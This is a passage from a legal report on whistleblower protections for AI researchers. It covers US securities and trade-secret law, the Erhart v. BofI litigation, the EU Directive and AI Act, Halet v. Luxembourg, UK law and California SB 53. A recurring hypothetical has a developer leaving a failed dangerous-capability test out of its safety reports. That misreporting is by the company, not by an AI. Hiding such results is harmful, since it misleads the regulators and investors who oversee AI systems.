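The best-known study of who uncovers corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They traced 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). The employees' share is far below the 40% that Ganz and Koch credit to whistleblower protections.

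In healthcare, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and the False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the recovered money. This reward probably explains some of the difference, but medical staff may also find false bills easier to recognise than an accountant's false valuation. Among the employees whose names were known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly.

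Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested the effect of money more directly. They used appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to obtain in parts of the country. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If rewards had mainly attracted baseless accusations, that share should have fallen.

Rewards may also prevent fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies that state laws had already exposed to it. They estimated that accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the first group relative to the second. Nobody can count undetected fraud, so the estimate depends on indirect measures.

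Protection against retaliation has a worse record. Richard Moberly (2007) examined more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation and 6.5% on appeal to the department's judges. Some complaints were surely weak, but Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. His figures predate 2010, when Congress strengthened these protections by doubling the filing deadline from 90 days to 180, making clear that the Act covers subsidiaries, and guaranteeing jury trials.

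Employees also respond to what they stand to lose. In another study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more workplace safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits. An AI researcher with a large block of unsold equity could lose much more than unemployment benefits would replace, so protecting that equity may do more to encourage her to report than a modest and uncertain reward.

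### When an AI danger becomes a securities violation

The SEC has authority over deception in the sale of securities but no general authority over dangerous products. In her complaints, Haugen therefore presented her concerns about teenagers as a claim that investors had been misled. An employee who wants to use the same laws to warn about an AI model has to show a similar connection between the model's risks and the deception of investors.

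The company does not have to be publicly traded. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private company, with raising more than $700 million from investors through false claims about its blood-testing technology. An AI developer could face a similar case if it told investors that its models had passed safety tests they had failed. The SEC may well be interested, since the National Law Review describes disclosures about AI as one of the agency's current priorities.

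In the omitted-test example, much depends on the wording of the safety report. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements to investors, but a half-truth can. If the company wrote that its tests had found no dangerous capability, the missing test makes that statement false. The employee has a much weaker case if the company merely described five tests without claiming they were the only ones.

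The omission must also matter to a reasonable investor. A dangerous capability could lead to lawsuits, a delayed launch or new regulation, all of which affect what the company is worth. But an investor might take the capability as proof that the model is powerful. The employee's case is strongest if the company repeated the misleading claim in documents it used to raise money.

If she reasonably believes that the company misled investors, she can give the management memo to the SEC, and Rule 21F-17 bars the company from using her confidentiality agreement to stop her. She can leave out the prompts in the test logs and the description of the model's design, because they would add little to a case about misleading investors.

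If she works at a listed company and tells only her manager, Sarbanes-Oxley can protect her. At a private company, she usually has to report to the SEC before she is protected. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank protects her for sending the memo to METR or to a journalist. If she helped write the misleading report, she may still qualify for a reward, but the SEC could reduce it, as it did in fiscal year 2025 for four people who had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

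A successful report could end in a penalty and a corrected statement to investors. Securities law would then allow the company to keep selling the model, as long as it disclosed the dangerous capability.

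## BofI v. Erhart: an auditor who took bank documents

A company can easily deny an allegation that comes without documents, but an employee who copies documents as evidence may break her confidentiality agreement. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, copied bank files and gave some of them to the government in 2015. The bank fired him and later sued him over the files. He sued the bank for retaliation, and the litigation lasted almost ten years.

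### What Erhart found

Erhart joined BofI in September 2013 after working as an examiner for FINRA, which supervises US stockbrokers. The bank had him sign an agreement not to disclose its trade secrets or other confidential information without written permission, and to return every file containing such information when he left. His job was to test the bank's controls, so he could see customers' accounts, internal audits and correspondence with regulators.

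The bank disputed much of what Erhart said he found. Erhart said that in December 2013 he discovered staff were recording calls to potential customers without telling them, which he believed was illegal in California. Managers told him to remove the finding from his audit report. He refused, but agreed to mark the report as attorney-client privileged because the managers feared that customers might use it in a lawsuit. He later came to believe that BofI had misled the SEC in its answer to a subpoena and was withholding information from its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California sorted his suspicions into 14 categories, from late payments into employees' retirement accounts to irregularities in the chief executive's own account.

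Erhart took his concerns to his supervisor, Jonathan Ball, who said he would present them to the board's audit committee. But on 5 March 2015, during an OCC examination, Ball walked out of his job. Erhart contacted the OCC the next morning and spent much of the weekend writing it a report of 10 to 15 pages. He had already contacted the SEC in January.

### Which files he copied

An earlier ruling by Bashant, also called *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), described what Erhart had taken. He emailed bank files to his personal account and printed audit reports and customers' account information. He also downloaded wire-transfer details, parts of loan files and communications from the OCC. He opened some documents on his girlfriend's computer because it had software his own lacked. He sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers, and said he wanted her to keep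 it safe in case something happened to him or to the information. He had heard that the bank was breaking into the locked cabinets at his desk.

After giving documents to the OCC, Erhart deleted some emails and files from his work laptop. *Erhart Order* (2016) quotes his explanation that he wanted to make it harder for BofI to follow his trail. The deletion was probably the hardest part of his conduct to defend, because he justified copying documents by saying he feared the bank would destroy evidence.

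### The dismissal and the two lawsuits

BofI tried to fire Erhart in March, after it had opened his cabinets and found a memo about the chief executive. It said he had been dishonest and had missed an important meeting, although its policy allowed dismissal only after three days of unexplained absence. Erhart went on medical leave before the bank could deliver the dismissal letter. The bank normally contacted employees before their leave ended, but did not contact him. On 9 June it fired him for failing to return.

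Erhart complained to OSHA in April and sued in federal court on 13 October. The New York Times reported the lawsuit the next day, and the share price of BofI's parent company fell by 30%. Within days the bank sued him for breach of contract, breach of loyalty, fraud and computer misuse, among other claims. It portrayed him as a rogue auditor who had obtained the chief executive's personal tax returns without his supervisor's knowledge and had sent a colleague a list of employees' stock awards.

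### Weighing the agreement against whistleblower law

BofI asked Bashant to rule before trial that whistleblower law gave Erhart no defence. Under California law, a court can refuse to enforce a contract if a public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Bashant found strong interests on the bank's side: people should keep their agreements, companies need to protect trade secrets, and customers expect a bank to guard their personal data. But she reasoned that whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and that a company may destroy the evidence before anyone investigates. She therefore considered each of Erhart's actions separately.

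| What Erhart did | Bashant's ruling in February 2017 |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the SEC and the OCC | The bank cannot enforce the agreement |
| Copied bank files | A jury must decide whether he reasonably needed them to support his allegations |
| Emailed files to his mother and used his girlfriend's computer | A jury must decide whether he was protecting relevant evidence from a reasonable fear of destruction |
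| Gave confidential information to the New York Times, according to the bank (he denied it) | Whistleblower law offers no defence if the bank proves it |
| Described bank information in his public lawsuit | A jury must decide whether he reasonably needed to do so to bring his claim |

She also relied on Rule 21F-17 for Erhart's disclosures to the SEC. For his disclosures to the press, she followed *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect leaks to the media. She applied the same reasoning to every statute Erhart had cited, including section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code.

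Bashant let Erhart argue his defence at trial but did not rule that he had acted lawfully. In 2020 she narrowed both sides' claims. Erhart had suspected executives of falsifying the accounts because the bank's chief credit officer said he was not responsible for the numbers once they reached the chief financial officer. Bashant held that no auditor with Erhart's experience could reasonably infer fraud from that remark.

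She also held that California's trade-secret statute replaces other tort claims (claims for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) over the taking of confidential business information. BofI had not sued under that statute, so its tort claims over the files could cover only the personal data of customers and employees. It could still sue Erhart for breaking his confidentiality agreement, because the statute does not affect contract claims.

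### The verdict and the appeals

The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2022, the jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 for defamation, according to Jury Verdict Alert's *Whistleblower sues bank employer*. The defamation award was for the chief executive's statement to investors, on a call, that Erhart was incompetent. The jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including breach of contract.

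Erhart received nothing for lost pay. Bashant barred him from claiming it because he had never given the bank an estimate, as she explains in her ruling after the trial. The jury thought he deserved punitive damages but could not agree on a sum, and a second jury awarded none. In September 2023 Bashant upheld the verdict and ordered the bank to pay $2.4 million for his lawyers, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023).

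BofI appealed, arguing in part that it would have fired anyone who failed to return from leave. In February 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously upheld the award (*Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank*, 2025). The bank had a written policy but no evidence that it had fired anyone else under it for not returning from medical leave. BNSF, by contrast, could point to two crewmates who did the same brake test as Curtis Rookaird and kept their jobs. BofI had also sued Erhart's mother and his former girlfriend, and the judges agreed that the jury could treat those lawsuits as a sign of animus. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 6 October 2025, according to Law360's page *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025).

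The verdict does not establish that employees may copy company files. The jury did not have to explain why it rejected the contract claim, and it may have thought that the bank had suffered no loss. BofI said it had fired Erhart for his absence, so nobody had to decide whether it could have fired him for the copying. Neither Bashant's rulings nor the Ninth Circuit's unpublished decision binds other courts, though judges may find the reasoning persuasive.

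The chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, separately sued Erhart in state court because the files included his personal information. A jury awarded him $1,502, and the judge then ordered Erhart to pay more than $1.3 million for Garrabrants's lawyers, according to Proskauer's *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024). A California appeals court overturned the judgment in December 2023 because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury, and sent the case back for a new trial. An employee who copies other people's personal data can therefore face lawsuits from them as well as from her employer.

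### How many documents are too many

In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the employer. Cafasso had copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages, and then sued the company under the False Claims Act. She had looked only at the file names. The judges saw "some merit" in an exception to confidentiality agreements for whistleblowers but left open whether to adopt one. They wrote that such an exception would not cover copying on that scale, and that the employee would have to show why she reasonably needed the documents.

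Bashant took her test from that passage. Erhart said he had chosen each document because it related to a particular allegation, and that he had come across all of them in his work. She had seen lists of the files and agreed that many appeared relevant. But relevance doesn't explain every choice he made. For example, he sent a spreadsheet of account holders to his mother, who, unlike the OCC, had no use for it.

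The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set out a more detailed test in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008). Kathy Niswander, a claims adjuster, had joined a lawsuit over unequal pay. She gave her lawyers confidential claim files that had nothing to do with pay, because she thought they would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The company fired her, and she lost her case. The court considered six factors, which later judges have also used in whistleblower cases:

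1. **How she obtained the documents.** In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee searched his supervisor's desk and copied a list that ranked staff for layoff. The Ninth Circuit called this a serious breach of trust.
2. **Whom she gave them to.** O'Day showed the list to a colleague who was due to lose his job. A lawyer or regulator is easier to justify.
3. **What they contain.** The court considers both how much they need to stay confidential and how relevant they are to her complaint.
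4. **Why she handed them over.** She is in a stronger position if she was answering a formal request for evidence in a lawsuit.
5. **What the employer's privacy policy covers.**
6. **Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.**

An employee of the software company Deltek did better on several of these factors. She forwarded documents to a home email account that she shared with her husband, but they were all relevant to her report, and she had good reason to fear that colleagues would shred the originals. In 2016 the Fourth Circuit upheld a decision that forwarding the documents would not have justified firing her.

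California courts do not have to follow the Niswander factors, which come from discrimination law, and may give more weight to a danger to the public. A judge who applies the factors weighs them together rather than adding up a score. The judge could excuse an employee who broke a privacy policy to save one crucial memo, but not one who broke the same policy to save a thousand irrelevant memos.

### The trade-secret immunity

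The Defend Trade Secrets Act became law in 2016, after Erhart had copied his files. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or a federal, state or local official, to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The immunity also protects an employee who includes a trade secret in a document filed in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if the document is filed under seal so that the public cannot read it.

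If her employer retaliates against her for reporting a suspected violation, she can also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in her lawsuit, again under seal. Erhart's complaint was public, and a journalist reported on it within a day. An employee who put a trade secret in a public complaint would lose this protection.

The immunity does not cover an employee who tells a journalist a secret for publication, because a journalist is neither an official nor an attorney and the disclosure is not made in confidence. METR could keep the secret, but it is a private organisation, so the immunity does not cover an employee who sends it a trade secret either. The quality of METR's staff and security makes no difference, and neither does the public interest in the disclosure, although European trade-secret rules do take that interest into account.

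The immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and it does not excuse an employee who breaks into a system to obtain the secret. Its text mentions only liability under trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue her for breach of contract, as BofI sued Erhart. She would need a public-policy defence like his.

Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that does neither cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from the employee under the federal Act.

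### The omitted-test documents

In the omitted-test example, the employee first needs a reasonable belief that the company broke a law, for instance by misleading investors. Without that belief, section 1102.5 and the trade-secret immunity would not help her, and a court would have less reason to refuse to enforce her agreement.

If she has that belief, she has a good case for giving the management memo to a regulator, because it is a single, directly relevant document. Her case is stronger if she received it in the ordinary course of her work. The memo contains no trade secret, so the immunity does not apply, but Bashant's reasoning about Erhart's reports to the government does. Keeping a copy at home is riskier. She could justify it if she had a specific reason to think the company would delete the original, but general distrust of management would probably not be enough.

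She should not copy the whole archive of test logs, as Cafasso might have done. She can write down the date of the omitted test, the file names and where the company stores them, so that a regulator can demand the originals. This also answers the last Niswander question, whether there was a less intrusive way to preserve the evidence. If she fears deletion, she could copy the part that records the result and leave out the prompts. Sending files to personal accounts, as Erhart did, would be far more dangerous here, because anyone who broke into her email could find instructions for drawing out the capability.

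She should not copy the description of the model's design unless a regulator needs part of it to understand the violation. The immunity would then let her disclose that part in confidence to the regulator or her own lawyer. Her safest first step is probably to see a lawyer before she copies anything, since the lawyer can tell her which files she needs.

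## European and British law: when an employee may go public

Judge Bashant held that whistleblower law would give Charles Erhart no defence if he had passed bank information to the New York Times. An auditor who did this at a European bank might have a defence. European Union law protects some disclosures to the press, usually after a regulator has failed to act. British law does too, if the employee meets several extra conditions. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further and ruled for a man who gave a journalist confidential documents about practices that broke no law.

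### Whom the EU Directive covers

The main EU rules are in *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive. Directives set goals that member states must achieve through their own laws, and the deadline for this one was December 2021. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, job applicants and former staff who learned of a problem through their work. It also covers colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish in the reporter's place.

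Under the Directive, employees can report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Conduct that keeps to the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose can also be a breach. Employees can report a reasonable suspicion that a breach has happened, a breach that is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. They do not need proof, but they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. The Directive does not cover a danger that has nothing to do with any EU rule, however serious it is.

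Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months after that, tell the employee what they are doing about it and why. She can skip this channel and report directly to the authority her country has designated, which also has seven days to acknowledge her report and three months to respond, or six in justified cases. Member states should encourage people to report internally first, but only where the company can deal with the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation.

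### When the Directive protects going public

Under Article 15, an employee who makes information public keeps her protection in any of these situations:

- She reported to an authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
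- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

These rules settle several points that the Right to Warn letter left open. They set a deadline and make an exception for emergencies. Under the Directive's preamble, appropriate action is judged by objective criteria, tied to the authority's duty to check the allegation and end the breach, so a polite reply does not count. If the employer disputes that the process failed, a court decides. An unanswered internal report is not enough under the first condition, because the employee must also have reported to an authority.

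The deadlines are long by the standards of AI development. An employee who goes directly to an authority may have to wait three to six months before going public, and one who reports to her company first could wait more than nine. A developer can release a new model in that time, so many AI cases would probably depend on the exception for imminent danger.

The Directive has no separate category for independent evaluators. Its preamble treats giving information to the media or civil society organisations as making it public. An employee who contacts METR on her own initiative would therefore probably have to meet the same conditions as one who contacts a newspaper, even if METR keeps the information secret. The exception would be if her company had hired METR to run its internal reporting channel, which the Directive allows.

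### Secrets, copying and the burden of proof

Article 21 goes well beyond the American trade-secret immunity. An employee who reports or publishes in line with the Directive does not violate any duty of confidentiality, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. She can use this defence against claims for breach of contract, defamation, copyright infringement and disclosure of trade secrets. It also covers disclosures to the press if she meets the conditions of Article 15. No employment contract or company policy can take these rights away.

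She is not liable for how she obtained the information either, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right, such as breaking into a computer system. This would have helped Erhart with the files he gave to regulators. It would have helped him less with the spreadsheet he sent to his mother, because the ordinary law still applies to anything not necessary for revealing the breach. The Directive also does not change national rules on classified information and legal privilege.

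In a retaliation case, the employee has to show only that she made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court presumes that the two are connected, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds for its action. Under the American contributing-factor test, she would have to prove the connection herself. Member states must also penalise both employers who bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers and people who knowingly report false information.

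National laws do not always meet this standard. Koivula and Koch, whose guide to the Directive and AI predates August 2026, note that a 2024 European Commission report found weaknesses in several countries' laws, including on retaliation. They add that many countries allow public disclosure only as a last resort. An employee generally has to sue a private employer under her own country's law, so she needs a local lawyer to tell her which version of these rights she has. Koch founded AIWI, and both writers favour whistleblower protection, but an advocate of the Directive would not be tempted to exaggerate how far national laws fall short of it.

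### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. It took effect on 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps that general starting date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows Article 87 unchanged.

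The postponements still matter to whistleblowers, because an employee can only report an infringement of a duty that is in force. The Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, someone who reports that a recruitment system falls short of them may not be reporting an infringement.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which cover most of what AI safety researchers worry about. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these risks include chemical, biological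 and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Some important risks remain outside the Act or in doubt:

- **Models that stay inside the company.** The European Union excluded research, testing and development from the Act until a model goes on the market or into service. Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the Directive would cover risks that arise solely from internal use.
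- **Risks the company has handled as the law requires.** If it tested the model properly, reported the results and reasonably judged the remaining risk acceptable, an employee who disagrees has no infringement to report.
- **Military and national security uses.** The Act does not apply to systems built only for these purposes.
- **Less powerful models.** The duties on systemic risk generally start at 10^25 computing operations, though METR (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office can include smaller models or exempt larger ones.

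A voluntary promise may fill part of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) points out that signatories commit not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The commitment covers risks as well as infringements, so an employee could rely on it even if her company had broken no rule. It is doubtful whether she could enforce it in court herself, since she is not a party to the Code.

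### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online channel for people who work with AI developers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, they can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets the Office's staff ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

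AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff members receive the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing anything that could identify her. The AI Office promises to meet the Directive's deadlines of seven days and three to six months. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but it concedes that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

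An employee who wants to stay anonymous should choose the complaint form carefully. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the AI Office also takes complaints from the public and from companies that build on other firms' models, and that both routes require a name.

The Commission's page gives no figures on how many people have used the whistleblower tool or what resulted from their reports. Until August 2026, the AI Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and people who reported breaches of the Act were not certain to be protected from retaliation, so early use would be a poor measure of how well the tool works now.

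People outside the EU can use the tool too. A researcher in San Francisco could send the AI Office evidence about a model sold in Europe, but the Directive protects people from retaliation only if EU law governs their employment relationship. She would have to rely on anonymity and any protection available under American law.

### The omitted test in Paris

Suppose the employee in the omitted-test example works in Paris, and her company has signed the Code of Practice. METR explains that signatories must send the AI Office a detailed safety report before they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market. They have to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can redact it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the test is missing from the report to the AI Office or from the published summary.

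If the test is missing from the report to the AI Office, the employee has good grounds to suspect an infringement. If the AI Office received the result and only the public summary omits it, her case is much weaker, because the company may have made a permitted redaction. She may not know which is true, but she could ask her manager, or ask the AI Office through the anonymous inbox.

She can give the management memo to her company's internal channel, to the designated French authority or to the AI Office. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as people who report to national authorities. She can report before the model's release, since a breach that is very likely to happen is enough. The Commission can demand documents from the company and run its own tests, so she can usually describe the test logs and let the Commission's staff obtain the originals.

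If the AI Office takes no appropriate action within the time limit, she can take the memo to a journalist. She could go to the journalist earlier if the release were days away and she reasonably believed the hidden capability might cause irreversible damage. In both cases the protection covers only what she reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach. That probably includes the memo and perhaps the test result, but it is hard to see how it could include the prompts or the description of the model's design.

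### Halet v. Luxembourg

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he saw a French television programme about the favourable tax arrangements that multinational companies had obtained from the Luxembourg authorities. It was based on documents that a former colleague, Antoine Deltour, had taken from PwC. Halet contacted the journalist and gave him 16 more documents, mostly the tax returns of multinational companies. PwC dismissed him, and a Luxembourg court eventually fined him €1,000. Luxembourg's courts came to accept Deltour as a whistleblower, although his leak was far larger, but they thought Halet's documents had added too little to the debate to justify the harm to PwC.

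Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears claims that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention covers 46 countries, including the UK. In 2021 a chamber of the court ruled against him by five votes to two. In February 2023 the court's Grand Chamber reversed that result by twelve votes to five and held that Luxembourg had violated his freedom of expression. It applied six criteria from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

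| Criterion | Finding in Halet's case |
|---|---|
| Other channels for the disclosure | The tax arrangements were legal, so the media were the only realistic option |
| Authenticity of the information | The documents were genuine |
| Good faith | Halet had not acted for profit or to harm PwC |
| Public interest in the information | The returns added to an important debate about how multinationals pay tax |
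| Harm caused | PwC's reputation had suffered, and Halet had breached professional secrecy |
| Severity of the penalty | A criminal conviction was disproportionate |

The judges disagreed mainly about the public interest and the harm. Luxembourg's appeal court had required the documents to reveal essential information that was previously unknown. The Grand Chamber considered this too strict, because a public debate can continue for years and later evidence can still inform it. It recognised a public interest, in decreasing order of strength, in information about illegal conduct, legal but reprehensible conduct, and matters that cause serious public controversy.

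The Grand Chamber also found that the appeal court had considered the harm to PwC without properly weighing it against the benefit of the disclosure. PwC had plainly suffered at first, but nobody had established any lasting damage. The Grand Chamber then also counted the harm to PwC's clients and the public's interest in professional secrecy, and still concluded that the value of the disclosure outweighed them all.

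*Halet* matters for AI because it does not require a breach of law. If omitting the test broke no rule, the employee in Paris could lose the Directive's protection and still argue that punishing her would violate the Convention. Her case for disclosing the memo would be strong because it is genuine and shows that the company misled the public. Failing to try the AI Office first might count against her. Publishing the prompts would count heavily against her because the court weighs harm to other people as well as to the employer.

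The ruling is less useful to someone who needs quick help. A complainant must first take her case through the national courts, and the European Court of Human Rights can only order the government to pay her. Halet waited more than ten years after his disclosure and received €15,000 in damages plus his costs. The judges were also closely divided, which suggests that employees will find it hard to predict how a similar case would end.

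### The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its researchers depend on British law. The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and did not adopt it. In the UK, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added protection for whistleblowers to the Employment Rights Act 1996.

A worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to somebody's health or safety, or deliberate concealment of any of these. The danger does not have to involve a breach of law, so for AI the Act is broader than the Directive. But if the danger is in the future, she must believe it is "likely", which an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penwell* took to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks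 a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe might fail that test.

A researcher in London may have a better argument based on a legal obligation, because British whistleblowing law covers obligations under any country's law. If Google sells a model in the EU and leaves a required test result out of its report to the AI Office, she can report the suspected breach of EU law to her manager and claim protection in a British tribunal.

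The Act makes protection harder to obtain the further the information goes from the employer. A worker is most easily protected when she tells her employer or a lawyer. The government publishes a list of regulators and other bodies, each with its own subjects. To be protected when she tells one of them, she must reasonably believe that the matter falls within its subjects and that her information is substantially true. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator, so she might have to present a safety problem as a matter of data protection or consumer law. The AI Office is a foreign body, so telling it would probably count as a wider disclosure.

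For a wider disclosure, including one to a journalist, she must meet all of these conditions:

1. She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true.
2. She is not acting for personal gain, which rules out selling her story.
3. She has already told her employer or a listed body much the same thing, or reasonably believes that her employer will penalise her if she does. If no listed body covers the subject, it is also enough that she reasonably fears her employer will conceal or destroy the evidence.
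4. Going public is reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and how the employer or regulator responded to any earlier report.

If the problem is "exceptionally serious", the third condition does not apply, but the disclosure must still be reasonable. The Act does not define the phrase. A hidden test result showing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon could well qualify, provided the employee could show that harm was likely.

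The Act sets no fixed waiting period. It is more generous than the Directive in that it can protect her if she goes to the press after only an internal report that achieved nothing. But it is less predictable, because she learns whether a tribunal thinks she acted reasonably only after she has lost her job. The tribunal can also consider who received the information when it judges reasonableness. It would probably look more favourably on a confidential disclosure to METR than on the same disclosure to a newspaper.

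A confidentiality agreement is void insofar as it would prevent a protected disclosure. A dismissed employee wins only if her disclosure was the sole or main reason for the dismissal, which is much harder to show than that it was a contributing factor. If she wins, the tribunal can award compensation without the cap that applies to most unfair dismissals. This could matter a lot to a researcher who has lost unvested shares.

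| If the employee in the omitted-test example gives the memo to | EU Directive and AI Act | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected if she reasonably suspects an infringement | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of law, a likely danger or concealment of either |
| A regulator | Protected without telling the company first | Protected if the regulator is listed for that subject |
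| METR | Probably the same conditions as for a journalist | The conditions for wider disclosure, with METR's discretion in her favour |
| A journalist | Protected after the authority fails to act in time, in an emergency, or if the authority is unlikely to help | Protected if she meets the conditions for wider disclosure |

### Should the law protect going public?

Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is urgent or grave, or when wrongdoing goes persistently unaddressed. They object that such protection would be unprecedented in the US. That is a reason to expect American legislators to resist it, and perhaps a reason to leave it out of a bill that might otherwise pass, but it does not show that the protection would do harm.

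Protection for going public also has some precedent in American law. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the law protecting federal employees covered his disclosure, because no statute specifically prohibited it. SB 315, an Illinois AI safety law that takes effect in January 2027, may provide a closer example. METR observes that it forbids retaliation for disclosing violations in good faith and does not specify who may receive the disclosures, so it may cover disclosures to the press.

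There are better arguments against protecting public disclosure. A court can reinstate an employee or compensate a company years later, but it cannot make published information secret again. The Directive protects an employee whose belief was reasonable but wrong, so the company and the public bear all the harm from her mistake. Legal protection would also worsen the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious employee would have less to deter her, and companies might tell their safety staff less, as Joshua Achiam feared.

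Supporters can reply that the possibility of publication gives companies and regulators a reason to take earlier reports seriously. A company that knows an employee may lawfully go to the press in three months has a deadline to fix the problem and can't just wait for her to give up. The conditions in Article 15 also direct most people to an authority first, which reduces the risk that a mistaken employee publishes something harmful.

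How well those conditions would work in the US depends on whether there is a competent regulator. In the EU, an employee can be expected to try the AI Office, which has technical staff and legal powers over developers. American agencies have much less authority over frontier models. If Congress copied Article 15, an employee could often claim that no agency was likely to deal with her report effectively and go straight to the press, so the exception would cover a large share of cases. A supporter would answer that publicity may be the only way to make a company respond in those cases. On either view, there is a strong case for creating a capable regulator before adopting the exception.

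Dangerous technical details need a firmer rule than either European law provides. The Directive's necessity test should exclude most of them, but it depends on what the employee reasonably believed, and an anxious employee may believe that nobody will take her seriously without the full logs. A legislature could protect disclosures to the press while excluding specified material, such as model weights and prompts that draw out a weapons capability. The law that protected MacLean already excludes public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits. Under such a rule, an employee could show a journalist the memo without risking her job, but would have to take the logs to a regulator.

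## California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI models that took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some employees who report a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. Until then, the state's general whistleblower statute protected an employee at an AI company only if she reasonably believed that somebody had broken the law. The European Court of Human Rights, by comparison, ruled for Raphaël Halet although the conduct he exposed was legal. SB 53 also makes certain misleading statements about safety illegal, which gives every employee more violations to report.

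### What section 1102.5 already protected

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which Shouse Law Group reproduces in full, applies to all industries. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She can tell any government or law enforcement agency, her manager, or a colleague who can investigate.

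Several details of section 1102.5 help AI researchers. The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, so a California company could not easily use the "merely doing their job" argument that worries Ganz and Koch. An employer may not punish an employee because it thinks she might go to the authorities, or because a member of her family did. She may also refuse to take part in something that would break the law.

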